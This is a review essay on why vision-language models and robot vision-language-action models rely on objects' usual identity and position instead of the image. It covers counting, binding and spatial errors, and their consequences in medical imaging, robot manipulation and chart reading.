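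This simple test was nearly solved by 2024, when Qwen2-VL-7B scored 98.3% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 98.5%. Pyo and Chiang argue in *Where's the Chicken?* that spatial errors have persisted despite huge increases in data and model size, so the cause must lie in the architecture and training objective rather than data alone. But adding more captions with the same omissions doesn't test whether better data would help, and the high scores show that the usual architecture can learn at least these four relations.

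The reporting-bias explanation also predicts that training on captions that state geometry would help. People write such captions more often when asked to. When Kamath and colleagues had annotators caption 100 photographs under COCO's instructions, 8% of the captions stated a spatial relation and 23% stated a count. Under Molmo's instructions, which ask for positions and counts, 21% stated a spatial relation and 43% stated a count.

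The researchers then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its score on a separate counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary data, 6.9% of which involved counting, raised it to 50.7%. Almost six times as much counting data therefore produced a modest additional gain of 3.7 points, or about 19 of the 507 test photographs.

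The test used ordinary pictures, so it doesn't show whether the extra data would reduce semantic anchoring. It might not, because a model can match the caption "a dog with four legs" to the right photograph just by recognising the dog. To reward counting, the training data would need dogs with unusual numbers of legs, or things that have no usual number, such as cups on a table. Reporting bias can explain why models learn little geometry from captions, but the canonical answer also depends on nearly all dogs in photographs having four legs.

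### Matching pictures by structure

Linking images to language can also help a model rely less on object identity. Nguyen, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Visual Similarity*, wanted a measure that would treat a row of matches at different stages of burning as similar to a row of bananas at different stages of ripening. They collected about 115,000 images and gave them captions with the names of objects removed, such as "transformation of {subject} over time". They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to match images with these captions, using the same kind of contrastive loss as CLIP.

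For each of 1,000 test images, each method picked the most similar picture from a large collection. GPT-4o then rated from 0 to 10 how well the two pictures shared an underlying logic. The trained VLM averaged 6.77, CLIP 5.91, and DINO, which learns from images without captions, 5.14. In direct comparisons with each of the other methods, people preferred the VLM's choice 42.5–60.7% of the time, and many of the remaining answers were ties.

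Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the language model's knowledge of the world is essential. When they trained CLIP and DINO on the new captions, both improved but still did worse than the VLM. However, the VLM is much larger than either encoder, so knowledge may not be the only reason for its lead. Knowledge also wasn't enough by itself, since comparing captions that the original Qwen model wrote without object names gave a score of only 4.86.

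The relations in this study are ones such as gradual change or a visual pun, not distances or angles, so the result doesn't show that the VLM became better at geometry. It does fit the digit experiment by Schrodi and colleagues, since the same loss produced a different kind of similarity when the captions left out object names.

### Encoders trained without captions

There is only weak evidence that encoders trained without captions represent geometry better, as they should if caption matching removes geometry from the encoder. In *Sophon* (2026), linear probes recovered the direction of one object from another about 85% of the time from CLIP, and about equally well from DINOv2, which is trained without captions. The failure appeared after the encoder, in the language models of four VLMs, whose vectors did not, on average, favour the correct direction word over its opposite at any layer.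 Training small additions to one band of layers didn't fix this.

*Data or Language Supervision* (2025) trained CLIP and DINO encoders under matched conditions and put each into LLaVA-1.5. On reasoning tasks, the VLM scored 41.2% with CLIP and 41.5% with DINO. CLIP's only large advantage was 7.5 points on reading text in images. This agrees with the finding by Fu and colleagues that DINOv2's better vectors did not produce a better VLM. Newer encoders combine the two kinds of training. According to *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026), SigLIP 2 is trained to predict hidden parts of an image as well as to match images with captions.

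The encoder's design may matter more than whether it learned from captions. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla built VLMs with the same training recipe but different encoders, all pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. They tested the VLMs on counting and localization (finding the object that a phrase describes). The encoders included ViT, the usual attention-based design, and VMamba, which scans the grid of patches in several directions.

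| Encoder | Further training | Image size | Counting | Localization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | None | 224 × 224 | 49.0% | 17.8% |
| VMamba-S | None | 224 × 224 | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| VMamba-S | Outlining objects | 512 × 512 | 53.9% | 45.0% |
| VMamba-S | Detecting objects | 1333 × 800 | 59.2% | 47.9% |
| VMamba-B | None | 224 × 224 | 54.1% | 27.9% |
| VMamba-B | Detecting objects | 1333 × 800 | 55.7% | 15.0% |

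VMamba-S and ViT-S were both trained on ImageNet labels, which identify objects but don't locate them, yet VMamba-S's localization score was more than double ViT-S's. Encoders trained only to identify objects can therefore differ greatly in how much usable information about location they retain. The gains from further training are harder to interpret because the images were also larger. Training on detection made localization collapse with two of the three VMamba encoders, including VMamba-B.

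Similarity between images depends heavily on which objects they contain. *Same Space or Not* (2026) gave encoders sets of four views of a scene, one with a changed layout, and had them pick the view least similar to the others. The CLIP encoders were right 19.0–21.7% of the time overall and only 5.0–9.9% when two objects had swapped places, compared with 25% for guessing. A swap leaves the same objects in the picture, so a view from an unusual angle was probably less similar to the others than the view with the swap. Encoders labelled only as vision transformers did about as badly, so the weakness isn't specific to CLIP. A probe might still recover the swap, as probes do for direction.

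### Visual vectors too close to language

Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Language Overwrites Vision* that the problem arises in the link between the encoder and the language model. Visual tokens and words need to share a space so that attention can compare them. They argue that training takes this alignment too far by adding large components to the visual tokens that reflect the general statistics of text and contain no information about the image. These components then obscure visual detail, a problem the researchers call over-alignment.

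To find the components, they took the vectors of words in training captions and computed their principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. The top few were almost the same for different collections of captions. For a visual token v, the correction is

v′ = v − Σᵢ ((v − m) · kᵢ) kᵢ

where m is the average text vector and k₁, k₂ and so on are the top directions. Suppose m is zero, k₁ is the horizontal axis, and two patches have the vectors (8, 1) and (8, −1). Their cosine similarity is 63/65, or about 0.97. Removing the horizontal part leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

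If over-alignment hides visual evidence, this correction should reduce errors without training, and it does, a little. On POPE, the test for absent objects, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 87.3 to 88.4 and LLaVA-1.5-7B from 82.8 to 83.8. On another hallucination test, the error rate fell from 28.6% to 25.1% for Qwen and from 38.8% to 29.9% for LLaVA. In pictures of dining tables, false reports of objects that often appear with tables, such as cups, fell by more than half on average.

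The researchers also applied the correction while fine-tuning the connector for captioning. An automatic judge scored Qwen's captions of aerial photographs at 74.7 out of 100 with the correction, 72.3 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, and 63.9 before fine-tuning. Most of the gain therefore came from fine-tuning rather than the correction.

None of these tests isolates geometry or structure. The "geometric" in the paper's subtitle refers to the arrangement of vectors, and the probes measured how well the visual tokens revealed 80 object categories. The correction could strengthen semantic anchoring, because it made object identity clearer. The logit lens decoded many visual tokens as words like "a" and "in" before the correction, and decoded the same tokens as words like "bench" and "refrigerator" after it. Measuring the bias rate on five-legged dogs with and without the correction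 would show whether it raises or lowers the bias, and would require no training.

### Features attached to the wrong objects

A model can also fail on geometry without any influence from meaning. To describe a red square and a blue circle, it has to keep each colour with its shape, which psychologists call the binding problem. People sometimes report a combination that isn't there, such as a red circle, when they only glance at a crowded picture. They avoid this error by attending to one object at a time.

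In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) propose that VLMs are like people who can only glance. They tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The models always found a green circle among red circles, even among 50. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell sharply as more were added. The number of objects alone can't explain this drop, because adding objects made no difference when colour was enough to identify the target.

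Counting showed a similar pattern. Accuracy was high up to about five objects and then dropped. It was best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects looked the same. In a third test, the models listed the objects in a scene and made more errors when it contained more sets like a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, which could lead a model to wrongly report a yellow X.

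In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that VLMs use an object's position as an index to track which features belong to it, and traced binding errors to failures of this system.

These results matter for the five-legged dog because its legs look alike and stand close together, which is the hardest case for binding. They also fit Rudman and colleagues' finding that labeling the sides of a heptagon with letters helped GPT-4o count them.

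The best training evidence comes from Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*. They fine-tuned one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer immediately and another to "point", writing each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering. Both learned to find a single target among 50 objects almost perfectly, but only the pointing version still did well when test pictures contained several targets, which should be easier. After training to count up to 10 objects, the immediate-answer version fell to 0% on larger counts, while the pointing version counted 11 to 15 objects well. Pointing also improved counting in photographs of real scenes, although both versions struggled with those even at the counts used in training.

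Pointing seems to change how the model uses the image. In Molmo-7B, a model trained to point, attention moved from object to object as the model wrote their coordinates. When the researchers replaced the attention for one object with the attention for a later one, the model continued from the later object and skipped those in between.

### Visual steps in sequence

Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, extend this idea beyond binding, arguing that models are bad at any task that requires several visual steps in a row because the models' steps consist of text. They used human response time to estimate how many steps a task needs and tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL.

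In one task, five of six drawings followed a geometric rule, such as having parallel lines, and the sixth broke it. Across 37 rules, the correlation between people's response time and the models' accuracy was −0.73. In another task, which asked whether a rotated letter was also mirrored, the same correlation across angles was −0.88. But people may be slow for any reason that makes a task difficult, and models tended to fail on the same rules that people got wrong more often (a correlation of 0.75). These correlations therefore don't show that sequential steps in particular are the cause.

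Models trained to reason counted separate shapes almost perfectly (99.7%) when each had its own colour, but did no better than ordinary models when the shapes overlapped. With tools for cropping and rotating images, o3 counted separate shapes perfectly even when they were all the same colour, and was nearly perfect at rotation, but the tools did not help it with overlapping shapes either. Written steps helped when a word could identify each object, and cropping helped when a box could isolate each one. Overlapping shapes may be a different problem, since the difficulty is finding their outlines, which people also did less accurately.

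Berman and Deng (2025), in *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, found related failures in pictures with almost nothing to recognise, so knowledge about objects can't explain the errors. People can easily judge whether a cluster of simple shapes reappears in a second picture after being turned or moved as a whole, but no model, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did significantly better than guessing. When the cluster stayed in place and only one of its parts might have moved, the strongest models improved by 12 to 17 points.

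Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers without prescribing the steps. The counting results suggest that this training helps with visual tasks only when reasoning in words can replace looking at the image, though the evidence is indirect because the compared models also differ in other ways. Budny and colleagues see more promise in systems such as ViGoRL and Ground-R1, which use reinforcement learning to tie each written step to a place in the image, but they did not test these systems. The pointing experiment used worked examples instead of reinforcement learning, and Haputhanthri and colleagues doubt that anyone could write such examples for a wide range of tasks.

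### Adding depth and coordinates

If models fail because a flat picture contains too little spatial information, giving them more should help. Gardea, Ji and Yen, at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in *What VLMs Need to See* by generating about 2,000 scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, with 19,024 questions. Five open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters answered from the image alone, or from the image plus a perfect depth map, a written list of exact positions and relations, or both. One model accepted only a single image, so it didn't receive the depth maps.

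The depth map lowered the average accuracy of all four models that received it, by 1.1 to 4.3 points. The written list lowered the average for four of the five models, although it contained the answers to most questions. The fifth, Gemma 3-4B, gained 13.1 points, but it had been answering yes to nearly every yes/no question about relations and distances.

For Qwen3-VL-4B, the list raised accuracy in identifying the nearest or farthest object from 65.3% to 86.9%, but lowered accuracy in counting from 77.1% to 60.2% and in comparing distances from 75.4% to 57.0%. The model seems to have relied on the text even for tasks where it had done better with the picture.

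Gardea and colleagues conclude that models have spatial information but lack the ability to use it. That is convincing for these models as tested, but nobody had trained them to read these depth maps for this task, so the result is weak evidence of what training with depth could achieve. Researchers reported gains for most of the earlier systems that Gardea and colleagues cite for adding depth or other spatial information, including some that involved training.

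With the image alone, four of the five models judged left and right correctly 89–93% of the time. This is much better than *Sophon* would suggest, so the ability must depend on the pictures and the questions. Scores were lower for judging which object was closer, from 50% to 79%. None of these objects has a usual position, so semantic anchoring plays no part in these errors.

### Which causes could produce the answer "four"

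Binding has the strongest support as a cause of poor counting, because training a model to attend to one object at a time generalized to larger numbers than it had seen. But binding errors alone would not make a model answer with an animal's usual number of legs. Reporting bias can explain why models extract identity so easily, and the digit experiment shows that the mechanism works. However, the share of spatial words poorly predicts how well a particular VLM performs. Over-alignment remains possible, but nobody has tested it on the relevant errors. The idea that caption training strips geometry from the encoder has the least support, since encoders trained without captions give little or no advantage inside a VLM.

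When shown a five-legged dog, a model most likely has trouble separating the legs and falls back on what it knows about dogs. If so, better counting should make it answer "four" less often, even if its knowledge of dogs stays the same. Molmo-72B's success with pointing on the altered animals in VLMBias supports this, but its training differs from that of other models in many ways. A cleaner test would be to train one model to point at coloured shapes, with no animals in the training data, and then measure its bias rate on five-legged dogs.

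## Failures in tasks that depend on exact structure

A model that relies on the liver's usual position will be right about nearly every patient, and a robot that reaches for the soup where it stood during training will usually find it there. Errors appear when a patient's anatomy is unusual or an object has been moved, and these errors can cause harm.

The evidence below comes from benchmarks, simulations and laboratory trials, not from systems in everyday use. None of the studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, but one tested the slightly older GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

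### Left and right on flipped scans

Mistakes about position have led surgeons to operate on the wrong side of the body or at the wrong level of the spine. Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Your other Left!*, tested whether VLMs can tell where organs lie relative to each other. They randomly flipped and rotated 4,878 cross-sections from abdominal CT scans, then asked yes/no questions such as "Is the left kidney below the stomach?" They told the models to answer from the image rather than from knowledge of anatomy.

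GPT-4o, Pixtral, Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro all scored about 50%. They may have been guessing, or they may have been answering from knowledge of standard anatomy, which gives the wrong answer about half the time when images are flipped and rotated. To find out which, the researchers also scored the left-right answers against standard anatomy.

| Model | Right for the image | Right for standard anatomy |
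|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 75.7% |
| Pixtral | 50.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 49.1% | 54.7% |
| Janus Pro | 49.0% | 49.3% |

GPT-4o's answers were based mostly on prior knowledge of the organs. In a second test, the researchers marked the two organs with letters, numbers or coloured dots. GPT-4o scored 59.7% when the question included the organs' names, as in "Is the left kidney (A) below the stomach (B)?" With only the letters in the question, its score rose to over 85%. Pixtral's score rose from 55.2% to over 75% with dots.

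This is unusually clean evidence of semantic anchoring, because only the names were removed, while the picture and the right answer stayed the same. One weakness is that left and right in radiology normally mean the patient's left and right, so a model could have answered on that basis while the researchers scored by the image's left and right. Removing the names also removes this ambiguity, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gain. If half of the questions were about left and right, and GPT-4o had scored 50% on those and 85% on the rest, it would have averaged about 68%, not 59.7%.

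Janus Pro and Llama 3.2 did poorly even with markers on a plain white background, so their results show only low accuracy.

The ambiguity is a bigger problem in a similar test. In *Med-Scout*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 medical images in which a model had correctly located the disease and turned them upside down. Qwen3-VL-8B changed its description of the location to match in 18.0% of cases, and Lingshu-7B, a medical model, in 20.5%. Asking for written reasoning raised these rates by at most 2.5 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the models rely on rigid priors, but keeping the old description may be correct unless the question clearly asks about the top of the picture. A radiologist looking at an upside-down chest X-ray would still describe a tumour in the upper lobe of the lung as being there.

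Flipping the images doesn't guarantee that a test requires measurement, either. In *Do Medical Vision Models Reason About Anatomy?*, Akash and colleagues (2026) trained 13 combinations of vision encoder and classifier to say which of two organs was further left in a CT slice. Each slice appeared both unflipped and flipped. Ten of the combinations scored above 96%, but on a second collection of scans all 13 scored between 48.7% and 69.8%. The researchers suggest that the classifiers had learned the usual arrangement of organs and could apply it to flipped slices by first detecting the flip.

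A simpler cause may be that the two collections store their slices in different orientations. On the second collection, most of the combinations also did worse than guessing at recognising whether a slice was flipped or rotated. Akash and colleagues also tested four older open-weight VLMs on the left-right questions. The models scored about 50%, but this result doesn't show what caused the low accuracy either.

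### Patients with unusual anatomy

Most of the pictures of altered objects described earlier were generated, which left open whether models make the same errors on real exceptions. Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, collected 100 real medical images of unusual anatomy and 100 of typical anatomy. The unusual images included horseshoe kidneys and hands with extra fingers. A horseshoe kidney, which about 1 in 500 people have, is two kidneys fused into one. The questions were simple, such as how many fingers a hand has or which side of the body the tip of the heart is on.

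The researchers tested 25 models and three medical students. The table shows the students' average and some of the models.

| | Typical anatomy | Unusual anatomy | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9% | 25.0% | 71.0% |

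All four models in the table reasoned before answering. The 25 models averaged 71% accuracy on typical anatomy and 28% on unusual anatomy.

The counting questions are more informative than questions with only two possible answers, which inflate the bias rate, as they did for the optical illusions. When a hand had extra fingers, the models answered five in 74% of cases. When the kidneys had fused, they answered two in 96% of cases. This is strong evidence that the models give canonical answers for images of real patients, as well as for generated images of dogs.

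The usual remedies did little to improve accuracy. Telling the models that the image might show rare anatomy raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points for seven models and lowered it by 6 for an eighth. Varying the amount of reasoning changed the scores of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on unusual anatomy by only 1 to 4 points. The largest Qwen3-VL model (235 billion parameters) scored 25.9%, and the smallest (2 billion) scored 25.0%. The models rarely answered "Unsure" when given that option.

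When the researchers prompted models with the false expectation that the anatomy was unusual, the models failed on the typical images instead. So the models seem to follow whichever expectation they have, even one from the prompt. This fits the idea that they fall back on expectations when they extract too little from the image. A misleading note in a patient's file could therefore cause the same kind of error.

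A model that miscounts kidneys may still make the right medical decision. In a small exploratory test, Mayer and colleagues asked three models to choose between treatments when the right choice depended on the anatomy in the image. The models did better on unusual anatomy than on typical anatomy because they tended to choose the more cautious option whatever the image showed. Their overall accuracy was close to that of a rule that ignores the image. The counting results therefore show a serious failure of perception, but they don't measure how often a model would recommend the wrong treatment.

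### Misplaced tubes on chest X-rays

Hospitals use chest X-rays to check whether breathing tubes, feeding tubes and catheters are correctly placed, and a misplaced one can be life-threatening. In *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 4,813 such X-rays. The models' balanced accuracy in telling misplaced devices from well-placed ones was between 41% and 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

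Plain accuracy would hide this failure, because only 10 of the 1,276 breathing tubes were in the wrong place.

Two radiologists read 377 of the X-rays on ordinary laptop screens, without zooming in. They did better than the models in all 42 comparisons, and 33 of the differences were statistically significant.

The models' failures were concentrated in X-rays that showed several devices, not in those with a misplaced device. This suggests that the models had trouble following thin, overlapping lines accurately, rather than that they relied on tubes usually being in the right place. However, the study included so few misplaced tubes that it could easily have missed a difference. It also used one model from 2024 and one small, cheap model, so it provides little evidence about what the best models can do.

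### Checking whether two brain scans line up

The newest models did much better at another medical task that depends on geometry. Researchers often combine an MRI scan, which shows the brain's anatomy, with a PET scan, which shows where a radioactive tracer has collected. The two scans must line up, or later measurements will come from the wrong part of the brain. Software aligns the scans, and people usually check the result by eye.

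In *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning*, Callaghan, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave this check to VLMs. They used 52 well-aligned pairs of scans and made a misaligned copy of each by shifting the PET scan by 2.5 to 10 millimetres, rotating it by 3.5 to 10 degrees, or both. They showed the models either a see-through overlay of the two scans or the PET scan with outlines from the MRI scan drawn on it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The "two examples" were one aligned pair and one misaligned pair.

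| Model | Release | Overlay, no examples | Overlay, two examples | Outlines, no examples | Outlines, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 67.3% | 88.5% | 57.7% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 82.7% | 82.7% | 50.0% | 54.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 87.5% | 97.1% | 74.0% | 87.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 72.1% | 89.0% | 75.0% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 70.2% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 74.0% |

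With the overlay, the two examples raised GPT-6 Astra's detection of misaligned pairs from 75.0% to 94.2%, and it never called an aligned pair misaligned. The examples therefore made it better at telling the two apart, not just more likely to report misalignment. Examples alone didn't help every model. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same accuracy with and without them, because with them it caught more misaligned pairs but also rejected more aligned ones.

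GPT-6 Astra can evidently judge small shifts and rotations well when they are visible in the image. This is good evidence against a general inability to see geometry, but it doesn't test semantic anchoring, because recognising a brain gives the model no reason to expect that two scans of it do or don't line up. A model that scores 97.1% here might still report two kidneys in a patient who has one.

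### Robots that reach for the old place

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM trained further to control a robot. Researchers often test VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Its test scenes are almost identical to its training scenes, so a robot can succeed by repeating the movements it learned.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the scenes and instructions in robot tasks. When they replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the robot reached for the place where it usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot still carried out the original task. Models that succeeded more than 90% of the time on the original tasks failed almost completely when the researchers moved the objects. On one group of tasks,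 OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded after the move, while the newer π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time.

These robots were repeating a memorised task, but the tests don't show whether the scene or the instruction triggered the memory. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, using simulations with six VLAs. They kept the scene the same but asked for a different object, which had stood somewhere else in its own training scene. A robot that follows the scene should go to the original task's object, one that follows the instruction from memory should go to where the requested object stood in training, and one that uses the image should go to where that object is now.

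OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA followed the scene. π0, π0-FAST and, most of the time, π0.5 went to where the requested object used to be. The second error resembles GPT-4o's answers about organs, because in both cases the usual position associated with the object's name overrides its position in the picture. But the "usual" position here comes from a narrow set of training demonstrations, whereas the position of the liver is a fact about people in general. These failures are better described as memorisation of the training scenes, and are semantic anchoring only in a loose sense.

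How far Zhang and colleagues moved the object also mattered. The table shows how often the gripper first closed on the right object after they moved it and left its old place empty.

| Distance moved | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 cm | 5.0% | 42.5% | 80.0% | 100% |
| 20–30 cm | 2.5% | 0% | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Over 30 cm | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 24.0% |

A robot that starts toward the old location may detect a nearby object and adjust. Visual feedback can therefore correct small errors even when it did not determine the destination.

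*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) reports similar errors by a robot instructed to put a named fruit on a plate. After the researchers moved the fruit, the robot grasped it in 3 of 18 attempts. When they instead named a different fruit, the robot reached for the original one in all 10 attempts.

### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

π0.5 did register where the moved object was. Inside the model, the tokens for the object's name paid 6.4 times as much attention to the object's new position as to an average part of the image. Zhang and colleagues then looked for the reason that the arm still went to the old place.

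The instruction can affect the movement by two routes. The part of the model that plans the movement can read image tokens that have taken in the object's name, or it can read the instruction directly. The researchers blocked one route at a time in 200 attempts with moved objects. The robot reached the object 29 times with both routes open, 0 times with the image route blocked, and 64 times with the direct route blocked.

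So the image was already influencing the arm, but the direct route was moving it back to the old place. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route had little effect, and the robot reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts. Training did not favor the image over the direct route, because both led to the same place.

The researchers used this result to correct the movements without further training. π0.5 plans a movement by starting from random noise and refining it in small steps. If v is the change that the model predicts at one step, the corrected change is

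v′ = v + a·v₁ − b·v₂

Here v₁ is the contribution of the image route, which is v minus the prediction with that route blocked, and v₂ is the contribution of the direct route, calculated the same way. The researchers set a to 5 and b to 1. Suppose v is −1, where positive numbers mean movement toward the object's new position. If the prediction is −1.4 with the image route blocked and 0.2 with the direct route blocked, then v₁ is 0.4 and v₂ is −1.2. The corrected change is −1 + 5 × 0.4 + 1.2 = 2.2, so the arm moves toward the object's new position.

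The correction raised the success rate from 16.6% to 40.8% on the tasks in which the researchers had swapped the object for another. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The correction works only if the model has located the object. It didn't help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, whose name drew little attention to the right part of the image. The researchers also chose a and b using some of the starting positions used in the final test, so the gain may be a little smaller in new situations.

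### Other reasons why robots fail

Robots also fail when the objects stay the same but the camera or the robot's starting position changes. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed one aspect of simulated robot tasks at a time. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 93.3% of the time with a new background and 74.2% with a new layout, but only 56.4% with the camera moved and 31.9% when the robot started in a different position.

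*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language-action models under 22 kinds of disturbance, such as blurred images and sensor errors. Success rates fell from 79.0–97.0% to 39.7–62.7%. Delaying the robot's movements alone cut success by about half on average, which reliance on object identity can't explain.

Tests that move objects can also differ greatly in difficulty. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 72.6% of the rearranged layouts in LIBERO-Plus but only 9.4% of the moved-object tasks in LIBERO-PRO. A newer system, *ΔWAM* (2026), succeeded 87.8% of the time on LIBERO-Plus as a whole, but its developers say it doesn't solve large rearrangements or changes of viewpoint.

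*LTM* (2026) tested whether a real robot running π0.5 could move a specified number of objects, from one to four, out of a box. The robot moved the right number in 11.25% of trials. It tended to keep removing objects until about as many were left in the box as had typically remained in the training demonstrations. Adding a memory of earlier steps raised the success rate to 82.50%.

The researchers see this as a sign that the model relies on a familiar scene. But π0.5 without memory receives only current observations, and an image of a half-empty box doesn't show how many objects the robot has already moved. Stopping at a familiar number may have been the best it could do, so the main fault was the missing memory.

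### Charts of familiar data

A model may have learned a chart's figures in training, so a correct answer doesn't show that it read the chart. Dong and Crisan (2025), in *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, describe conflicting results on a standard chart-reading test. Hong and colleagues used a modified version of the test and found that GPT-4o and Gemini did worse than people and relied on internal knowledge, which points to anchoring. Li and colleagues found that models including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did as well as people or better, but those scores could come from either reading the charts well or recalling the figures.

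Dong and Crisan looked at which parts of a chart influenced the answers of four open models and found that the models could locate the relevant features, such as a particular bar. This makes pure recall less likely, but a model can attend to the right bar and still take its value from memory, just as π0.5 attended to the moved object but reached for its old location. A better test would be to change the bar's height and check whether the answer changes too.

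### Workarounds and their limits

The simplest workaround is to crop the image, though someone has to know where to crop. *Med-Scout* took 200 cropped images in which a model had correctly identified a lesion and showed that model the full images. Qwen3-VL-8B found 69.5% of the lesions again and Lingshu-7B found 80.5%, so they found the rest only in the cropped images. But the test left out lesions that a model might have found only in the full image, so it overstates the benefit of cropping.

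Another option is to have a specialised program mark the organs and ask the VLM only about the marks. GPT-4o reached 85% on flipped CT slices this way. Wolf and colleagues suggest placing the marks with segmentation software, which outlines each organ automatically. This works only if the software identifies the organs correctly in unusual patients.

Rassekh (2026), in *Mirror Stress Test of TotalSegmentator and CADS*, found that two such programs often don't. He mirrored CT scans from left to right, ran the software on both versions, mirrored the second result back and compared the two. The measure was the Dice score,

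Dice = 2 × overlap / (size of first outline + size of second outline)

which is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't overlap. With both programs, the average score was about 0 for the spleen and between 0.33 and 0.40 for the liver. In one scan, both programs labelled the liver as the spleen and the spleen as the liver.

The developers had trained the programs without mirrored scans so that the programs could learn to tell left organs from right ones. The programs therefore use an organ's position to identify it, rather than using its identity to infer its position. About 1 in 10,000 people have mirrored organs. The programs could put the marks on the wrong organs in such a patient, and a VLM that read the marks perfectly would still give the wrong answer.

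A separate program can check the orientation of a scan first. *A Neural Network Approach to Identify Left–Right Orientation of Anatomical Brain MRI* describes one that is right more than 99.8% of the time. An error rate of 0.2% would still mean 200 mistakes in 100,000 scans, so if reversed scans are rare, many flagged scans could be normal. The developers therefore recommend checking flagged scans against the orientation recorded in the original file.

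Callaghan and colleagues trained small models to check brain scans. They found that these models could match or beat the leading VLMs on that task, but did much worse with other kinds of scan or when the images were presented differently.

Measuring with code helps when the program can get the quantities it needs from the image. In *VisualCoding* (2026), tools raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 55% to 90% on puzzles about the outline around a set of points, but left it at 5% on counting cubes. Code can calculate the outline exactly once it has the points' coordinates, but it can't measure cubes that are hidden from view. There were only 20 puzzles of each kind.

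Güzel and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a specialised AI system raised radiologists' accuracy at identifying misplaced breathing tubes from 79.3% to 89.0%. The general models in their own study would be of little help with this task, because they missed most of the misplaced devices.
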